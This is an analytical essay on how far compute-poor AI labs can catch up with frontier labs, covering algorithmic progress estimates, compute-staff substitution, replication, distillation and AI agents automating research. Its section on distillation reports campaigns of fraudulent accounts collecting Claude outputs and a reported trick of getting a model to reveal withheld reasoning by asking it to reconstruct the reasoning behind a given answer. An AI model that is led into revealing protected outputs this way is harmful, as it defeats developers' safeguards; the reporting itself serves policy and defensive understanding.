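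This shows that the size of a training run can be a poor guide to capability when labs are changing their methods, which is also when an entrant has the best chance of catching up. Compute still matters, because OpenAI had an enormous amount of it for the experiments behind GPT-5, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### How fast the cost of matching an old model falls

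An entrant can also wait, because better methods and data keep reducing the compute needed to match capabilities that another developer has already reached. Researchers call this catch-up algorithmic progress. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is possible and can learn from the model that got there first.

Estimates vary widely for how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, estimates that this requirement falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects earlier estimates, most of them between threefold and 20-fold, and gives a best guess of tenfold, with a range of twofold to 50-fold. At the low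 end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6-fold a year when the data and the size of the model stay the same.

The rate determines how long a lab with a tenth of the compute has to wait before it can match a given model:

months = 12 × ln(10) / ln(yearly fall in compute)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait for a lab with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 59 months |
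| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

Open-weight models have recently been about four to eight months behind the frontier, which fits the faster rates better. But labs train for popular benchmarks, which makes both the lag and the compute requirement look smaller than they are. The calculation also assumes that the entrant is as efficient as the best lab at the time.

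The MIRI study used what Epoch AI calls the "lines on a graph" approach. For a given capability score, it found the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models gives the rate of progress. Across a range of scores, the median rate was 16-fold a year and the weighted average was 57-fold.

This method is very sensitive to the first model on each line. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later. By Epoch AI's account, the two performed similarly, but GPT-5 took about a fifth of the training compute. If the required compute really fell fivefold every month, the yearly rate would be:

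5¹² ≈ 244 million

OpenAI was already more efficient than xAI, but the method wrongly counts that difference as the whole field becoming five times as efficient in a month.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a less extreme case. It came out nine months after Grok 4 and scored 149.7 on Epoch AI's index, about level with GPT-5 and probably a little above Grok 4. DeepSeek pretrained it with about a fiftieth of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4 in total. The gap in pretraining compute alone is smaller, since roughly half of Grok 4's total went on reinforcement learning, which the DeepSeek figure leaves out. Still, DeepSeek would have found it much harder to match GPT-5 with a fiftieth of GPT-5's compute. An entrant can catch an inefficient leader far sooner than an efficient one, so a single average for both isn't very useful.

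Wasteful models, however, explain only part of the MIRI result. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which critics considered inefficient, the average falls from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stays at 16. A comparison within one company also suggests fast progress. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about an eleventh of the compute, a rate of about 46-fold a year. But Alibaba trained the newer model partly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, whose compute the comparison leaves out.

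### Why the estimates disagree

Other researchers use a statistical equation to relate capability to compute and time. This avoids depending on a few record-setting models, but it usually assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the equation underestimates progress if labs with better methods also train larger models, because it attributes some of the effect of their methods to compute, and overestimates progress if those labs train smaller models. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's post, accepts that the true rate of progress could be as little as a ninth of what one of his own papers found.

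Part of the measured progress may also come from growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed individual improvements from small models to measure each one's effect, and those they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other known improvements added a further gain of less than tenfold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

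They attribute this to some improvements helping large models much more than small ones. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. They extrapolate that the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

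If this is right, a lab with few chips benefits less than other labs from reading the same papers. But the largest of these experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³, which is well below the frontier. Epoch AI also thinks that improvements in training data may explain much of the progress. Such improvements would help a small lab more, provided it can buy or generate the data.

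*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that several well-known estimates agree on a halving time of six to eight months. The agreement is less reassuring because one estimate measures the compute needed for training and another measures the price of using a finished model. The rate of progress was still disputed in August 2026, when *The Closing Window* (2026) put the range of estimates at threefold to 60-fold a year.

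### Whether staff can replace compute

A lab that can't get more chips and doesn't want to wait might hire more researchers. They could design experiments more carefully and choose better ones, so that the lab would need fewer. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this works. They wanted to know whether AI researchers could speed up AI progress without more chips, but an entrant with too few chips faces much the same problem. Their model of research is:

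rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the lab's methods, and φ determines whether ideas get easier or harder to find as those methods improve. F is research effort, λ allows for waste when many people work at once, and θ is a constant. Research effort combines research compute, K, with staff, L:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets the relative importance of compute. The key parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, a lab can largely make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other, but if σ is below 1, the scarce input limits what the lab can do.

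Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how labs responded to prices. If a lab always chooses the cheapest mix, then:

ln(K / L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If chips became half as expensive relative to staff, a lab would use about six times as much compute per employee with σ at 2.58, and the same amount as before with σ at zero.

The study used 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and compute per employee had risen a great deal. This gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which would make staff a good substitute for compute.

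But the compute needed for a useful experiment may grow with the models. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. That number is proportional to research compute divided by the compute used for training. The new equation is:

ln(K / L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

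This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra staff achieve nothing without extra experiments.

### Why the second estimate may be built in

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They had one press report that OpenAI's research compute cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The left side of the equation then becomes:

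ln(K / L) = ln(training compute) − ln(3) − ln(L)

Training compute is now on both sides of the regression, which can account for it exactly with a coefficient of 1, corresponding to σ = 0. That leaves only changes in the number of staff for the price term to explain. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level for every lab in every year, so the data can't show what labs do when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

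The ratio is also doubtful. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's development compute in 2024, which implies that everything else took nine times as much compute as the final runs, rather than a third as much. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

The first estimate has a similar weakness. It also uses training compute as a stand-in for research compute, and labs had many reasons to train larger models besides cheaper chips. Training runs grew for years while compute got cheaper, so training compute and compute prices would be correlated even if labs had never substituted one input for the other. The staff figures also don't separate researchers from salespeople.

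The result also changes with the method. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89. They describe this as similar to their main result, but it is on the other side of the threshold of 1. The practical difference is large. Suppose compute and staff have equal weight, and an entrant with a tenth of the leader's research compute wants to match its research effort:

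| Version | σ | Staff the entrant needs, relative to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | 2.5 times |
| Data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 3.7 times |
| Different price of compute | 0.89 | 24 times |
| Near-frontier experiments | About 0 | No number is enough |

With equal weights, no number of staff is enough once σ falls below about 0.77. The number of staff needed also depends on the weights. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. If that is also its weight, and σ is exactly 1, the entrant needs 100 times the leader's staff, compared with ten times under equal weights.

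Labs report mixed evidence on whether results from small models hold at larger scale. The Tülu team found that they usually did, so careful people could save a lot of compute in post-training. But according to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Extra staff may therefore be more useful to an entrant that adapts an existing model than to one that pretrains its own.

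A year later, Whitfill and Wu co-wrote a broader study, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which still treated this as unsettled. Its list of the biggest unknowns includes how labs divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and inference. Labs could publish those figures without revealing how they train their models.

Even better accounts would show only what labs chose to do. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves a model. Random assignment would remove the problem that labs with more chips also tend to have different staff, data and goals. The experiment would be affordable with small models, but only a lab with enough compute for a frontier training run could check whether the results hold at that scale.

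## Experiments and disclosures on copying: replication and distillation

An entrant that can't afford its own experiments can try to copy another lab's results. Replication means rebuilding a method from papers, hints or just the knowledge that it works, and it depends on researchers who can fill in the missing details. In distillation, a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires access to that model. Labs often do both, so it is hard to tell how much either contributes to a particular model.

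### How long replication takes

DeepMind showed AlphaFold 2's results in late 2020 but didn't publish the full method until 15 July 2021. Until then, outsiders knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or training techniques. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. On proteins from a 2020 competition, RoseTTAFold's predictions scored 80.3% for similarity to the real shapes, and AlphaFold 2's scored 90.2%.

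Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. The estimate assumes that 64 Nvidia V100 chips ran for four weeks at 30% of their ordinary 16-bit speed. But V100s have special circuits for matrix arithmetic that are about four times faster. If the team used those at 30% of their speed, RoseTTAFold took nearly twice as much compute as AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold therefore shows that outsiders can quickly come close to a leading model's performance, but not that they can do it with less compute.

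OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, is closer to what an entrant would want to copy. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 and the full model that December. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after the preview. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical paper, compares R1 with the full o1:

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
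| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Code editing (Aider) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| Factual recall (SimpleQA) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek had copied the new skill well, but R1 still knew fewer facts, which a model learns mostly in pretraining.

The method was simple. DeepSeek gave its V3 base model problems with checkable answers, had it make 16 attempts at each, and rewarded the correct ones. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper also reported that DeepSeek had tried scoring each step of the reasoning and a tree search like AlphaGo's, but neither worked well enough, so readers could skip those experiments.

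R1's training took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is less than 6% of what V3's pretraining took, and the main runs lasted about 12 days in total. The $294,000 excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model. The low cost also depended on already having V3, because the same kind of training failed on DeepSeek's models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. A lab could copy o1's main advance cheaply once it had built or borrowed a strong base model.

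Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, including pretraining, and that o1 took about ten times as much. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o. Release dates are also a rough guide to replication time, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks of the announcement.

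R1 may not be a pure case of replication. DeepSeek says the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it didn't add them on purpose. It therefore tried reinforcement learning on a small Alibaba maths model that came out a month before o1. That model reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. So a model can learn to reason without examples from o1, but this doesn't show that R1 did. According to Nathan Lambert's Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its models into revealing their hidden reasoning.

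### Learning from answers and from probabilities

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google introduced distillation in 2015, for image and speech recognition. Their student model learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. A language model can learn from its teacher's probabilities for each next token, as Xiaomi's student model did, or just from the text that the teacher writes:

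from text: loss = −ln p(student), for the token the teacher wrote

from probabilities: loss = −sum over possible tokens of p(teacher) × ln p(student)

Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A written answer contains only one of these tokens, so the student would need many answers to learn how likely each one was. If the student trains on the probabilities, it gets all three at once. Over enough answers, the average loss on the written answers equals the loss on the probabilities, so the practical difference is how much data the student needs.

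*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most frontier models don't reveal their full probabilities, so outsiders usually have to work with text. A lab that distils its own models can use the full probabilities. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its own models, according to Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. People now use "distillation" for training on either a model's text or its probabilities.

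### What students learn in experiments

DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with R1 and fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen models on them, without reinforcement learning. It also trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
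| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

The two 32B models are the most useful comparison because they started from the same base model. Distillation beat reinforcement learning by 26 points on AIME, and probably took much less computation. Distillation was more limited in the smaller models. The 1.5B model did well on MATH-500, which is easy for current models, but its GPQA score wasn't far above the 25% expected from guessing. All of these tests reward reasoning, so they don't show whether the distilled models picked up R1's general knowledge or its writing.

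Newer experiments have had mixed results. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning written by commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Llama model then scored between 52% and 55% on school-level word problems, compared with 3% after training on questions and answers alone. On harder maths problems, it scored between 12% and 16%, compared with 11%. It had no previous fine-tuning, so some of the gain on the easier problems may come from learning how to set out an answer.

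A student that already has good post-training may gain nothing. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a newer Qwen model twice its size:

| Test | Before | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH-500) | 68.4% | 67.8% |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 94.5% | 91.5% |
| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 8.04 | 8.20 |

When the researchers removed the teacher's reasoning and left only its answers, the student's maths score fell to 31.4%.

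Distilling from a teacher in another model family can also reduce a model's performance. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports that models got worse after training on a Llama model's outputs, but usually recovered quickly after some training on ordinary chat responses they had written before the distillation. The loss therefore seems to come largely from copying the teacher's style of reasoning rather than from forgetting how to do the tasks.

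None of these experiments covers a broad range of skills, and the students are tiny by frontier standards. *How far behind are open models*, which compares models on 17 benchmarks, provides indirect evidence. Open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six on public ones. Distilling skills that the public tests measure would produce this pattern, but so would training on practice questions.

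### Can copying make up for a tenfold compute gap?

In April 2026 Epoch AI argued that copying could reduce a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but probably not eliminate it. A gap that size is realistic, since on an annualised basis Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

A technique narrows the gap between a poorer lab and a richer one only if it helps the poorer lab more. If both become three times as efficient, the gap stays the same. Epoch AI considers three ways a poorer lab might gain more: inventing better methods, replicating other labs' methods, and distillation.

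According to the paper, poorer labs probably won't invent better methods faster than richer labs, which can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Higher pay doesn't guarantee better ideas, and DeepSeek has invented important ways to save compute. But it also published them, so its richer rivals could use them too.

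On replication, Epoch AI says that knowledge flows in both directions between leaders and followers. This probably understates the benefit to followers, since a leader gains only from methods it doesn't already have. But Chinese labs publish far more than American ones, which gives the leaders more to copy.

Epoch AI adds that a follower needs perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leaders keep improving. Three months is reasonable for a change to pretraining, but R1's reinforcement learning took days. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final runs, which is a stronger point because it shows that copying hasn't made experiments unnecessary. Nobody knows how many more experiments the two companies would have needed without copying.

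Distillation is the most promising of the three, and Epoch AI guesses that it makes compute several times more effective. It offers three pieces of evidence:

- **R1's students.** Compared with ordinary Qwen models, they saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA and far more on MATH. Epoch AI itself suspects that such large and uneven savings wouldn't hold across a wider range of tests. It also says the students learned from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text. The correction helps the argument, because outsiders can do this too if they can get the teacher's reasoning.
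- **Olmo 3.** It beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, and its post-training included synthetic examples with long reasoning. Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit, since Olmo 3 had other improvements as well. But Lambert says in Interconnects that the team used millions of chip-hours to generate synthetic data. Its whole training sequence took about 1.4 million, so much of the saving may disappear once the data is included.
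- **OpenAI's small models.** People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, and the mini version probably has several times fewer parameters. OpenAI could use everything it knew about the larger model, however, and an outsider can't.

"Several times" is therefore a plausible guess with no direct measurement to support it. If distillation made compute three times as effective for a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute, the regression by Mertens and colleagues implies that the lab's exam score would rise from 50% to about 59%. That would close roughly half the gap to the leader's 69%.

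Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning, because the student model has to learn from its own attempts, not those of another lab's model. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that distillation is becoming less important for this reason. Labs use it mainly to start teaching a model a new skill, often with about a million examples, before a long post-training process.

A student model isn't necessarily limited to its teacher's level. Lambert points out that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from unreleased versions of Opus. An outsider without access to those versions would find this harder to repeat.

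### Anthropic's accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training material from Claude.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
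| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic says it identified the labs from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It didn't publish those records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

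Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion. The amount collected is enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably, although many of the tokens may be repeats because coding agents resend much of the earlier conversation with each request.

He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. That seems right for a large model's general ability. But 150,000 is almost a fifth of the number of samples DeepSeek used to distil R1, so the exchanges could have helped with a narrow skill.

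### The US advisory and China's response

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies described distillation as "the core" of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The advisory is good evidence that distillation was common, but it gives little reason to call distillation the core. It argues mainly from the scale of the campaigns and doesn't measure how much any model improved. Some details are also doubtful. For example, it says DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 on outputs from models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those two hadn't been released by then. DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 later in 2025, so the agencies may have combined several versions under one name.

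They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have mattered, because the public got access to it only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have added some fine-tuning in that time, but it must have finished most of the work already. The agencies may have evidence that they can't publish.

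China rejected the accusations the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Its officials had already discussed the subject with the US Commerce Department in July, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use to build competing models.

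Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into industry. In one early project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

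Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, took a similar view to those two people. She thought the campaigns must have brought some benefit, but that distillation was unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese labs could follow so closely. Her view fits the experiments better than the official's claim does. Distillation can speed up post-training a lot, but a lab still needs a strong base model, and DeepSeek and Moonshot both pretrained their own.

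### How the leaders protect their models

Leading labs can cut off suspicious accounts, but resellers make this hard to enforce. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a congressional inquiry found Chinese companies kept their access through resellers and foreign intermediaries even after American labs tightened their controls. Toner warned that stricter checks would also block legitimate customers.

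Labs can also hide a model's reasoning. OpenAI has done so since o1, and Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, probably because it feared distillation. In *DistillGuard*, training on answers alone made the student model worse, which suggests that hiding the reasoning can work very well. But many services show a summary of the reasoning, and student models in *The Distillation Game* still learned something from summaries. DeepSeek reportedly got around hidden reasoning by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it.

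The US agencies recommend a less visible defence, in which a lab slightly alters its model's answers when it suspects distillation. A student model trained on those answers would learn less, and its developers might not realise why. But if the lab suspected the wrong customer, that customer would unknowingly be paying for worse answers.

Withholding the best models is harder for entrants to get around. If an entrant needed two months to collect answers and train on them, a delay like the 15 weeks before Fable 5's public release would put its student model more than five months behind what the leader's own staff were using. The leader loses sales during the delay, so it has a reason to keep it short. Lambert doubts that any leading lab will stop selling access altogether.

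In July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions and export blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

These measures probably hurt independent labs most. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that such labs distil because they lack good data, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from the parent's other products. But the larger companies may distil too. Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude.

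An entrant that loses access to Claude or GPT can still learn from open-weight models, which it can run on its own chips. It can read all their reasoning and use their full output probabilities. These models are some months behind the frontier, but Lambert says the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that the Olmo team had trouble updating its recipe to use stronger teachers. MiniMax's quick switch to Anthropic's new model, however, suggests that at least one lab thought a newer teacher was worth having.

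## The labs' own measurements: AI systems doing the research

Labs also use their models to do research. A coding agent can write training software, launch an experiment, monitor it and work out why it failed. Entrants can buy similar agents, so both they and the leaders should get faster. The gap will widen if the leaders gain more. Most of the evidence on these gains comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's measurements of their own work.

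### What OpenAI's agents finish

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. *Research acceleration* (2026) explains how OpenAI measured this. The company took real tasks that its researchers had given to agents and had an AI classifier judge whether each one succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

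OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The results varied a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving.

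The 46% is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand to agents, so it doesn't measure the share of OpenAI's research that agents can do. The rate will rise as researchers learn which tasks suit agents, even if the agents don't improve. It will understate the agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents get better.

Leaving out uncertain cases could also skew the reported success rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, the classifier can judge 50, and 23 of those succeed. The reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anything from 23% to 73%. OpenAI's September post doesn't give the share of tasks it left out.

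### What the agents cost

OpenAI's researchers now use agents far more than they did in the spring. The investor Tunguz (2026) gives the median for late March, and IT之家's *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026) gives the July median. The last row uses OpenAI's November post and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Median researcher, per day | Heavy users, per day |
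|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | |
| July | $162 | |
| Mid-August | More than $600 | More than $7,000 (top tenth) |
| November report | $2,400 | Up to $23,000 |

In the Epoch AI analysis *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson looked for dates when the growth rate changed and fitted a separate trend to each period. Recently, use has doubled roughly every month. The median figures agree, since a rise from $14 to $600 in under five months is almost five and a half doublings.

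These amounts use OpenAI's customer prices, so its own costs are probably lower. At $2,400 a day for 250 working days, the median researcher uses $600,000 of agent time a year. That is more than the roughly $560,000 per employee that MiniMax spent on all its compute in 2025, including training. An entrant with a similar budget couldn't pay list prices for agents on OpenAI's scale and also train a model.

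OpenAI also calculated that by mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The Rundown AI points out that this measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce.

### Anthropic's share of work led by Claude

Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's prospectus gives a figure of more than 90% for September. Code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

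Anthropic has also tried to measure who leads its research. It says the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two are how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its compute.

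Anthropic's own models rated the work, and people supervised the part that Claude led. The result depends on what the models counted as leading and how well they recognised people's contributions. If a researcher spends a week deciding which problem is worth solving and Claude does the rest, Claude might get credit for most of the work even though the researcher made the most important decision. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators check such figures from inside the company.

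Some of Anthropic's other tests come closer to measuring judgement. The Next Web describes one that used difficult points in real research sessions, where a researcher had to choose the next step. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

### More code and faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends half their time writing code, and agents make that part ten times faster:

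overall speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

Even if coding took no time, the researcher would finish projects only twice as fast, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

If every project needed the same amount of code, the researcher's code output couldn't more than double either. Anthropic's 45-fold rise must therefore mean that its engineers also do other things faster or write much more code per project. Some of the extra code may test ideas that nobody would have bothered with before, and most of those ideas may fail. Thomas Kwa of METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, has tried to infer Anthropic's speed-up from its code output, but some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

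OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. The company also had much more compute than in 2025, so agents may not have caused the increase. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of activity.

It is also unclear how much more productive staff must become to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that this would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it saw, or about 40-fold if that gain was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that about a fivefold gain should be enough. A fourfold gain would then imply that progress was already close to doubling.

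The fourfold figure may itself be wrong. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

### METR's visit to Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside check on the company's claims. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

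The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other labs do. Some of the difference could also come from Anthropic catching up with rivals, which would raise its own pace without raising the frontier's.

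*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen only about 1.2-fold without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But Globaia notes that AI was mostly helping researchers and couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

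Anthropic's public estimate was slightly lower. In August, the company wrote that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two times and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

Readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative in order to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes its research data would help competitors, which is a small piece of evidence about how much know-how entrants lack.

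### The feedback loop

Better AI can speed up research, which produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues model the loop by asking what would happen if a lab's staff and chips stayed the same. In their model, progress keeps accelerating if:

a + (b × c) > 1

When existing methods get 1% better, new improvements come a% faster. In most industries, a is below 1 because people find the easy ideas first. A 1% improvement in methods also raises the AI's capability by b%, and each 1% increase in capability makes new improvements come c% faster.

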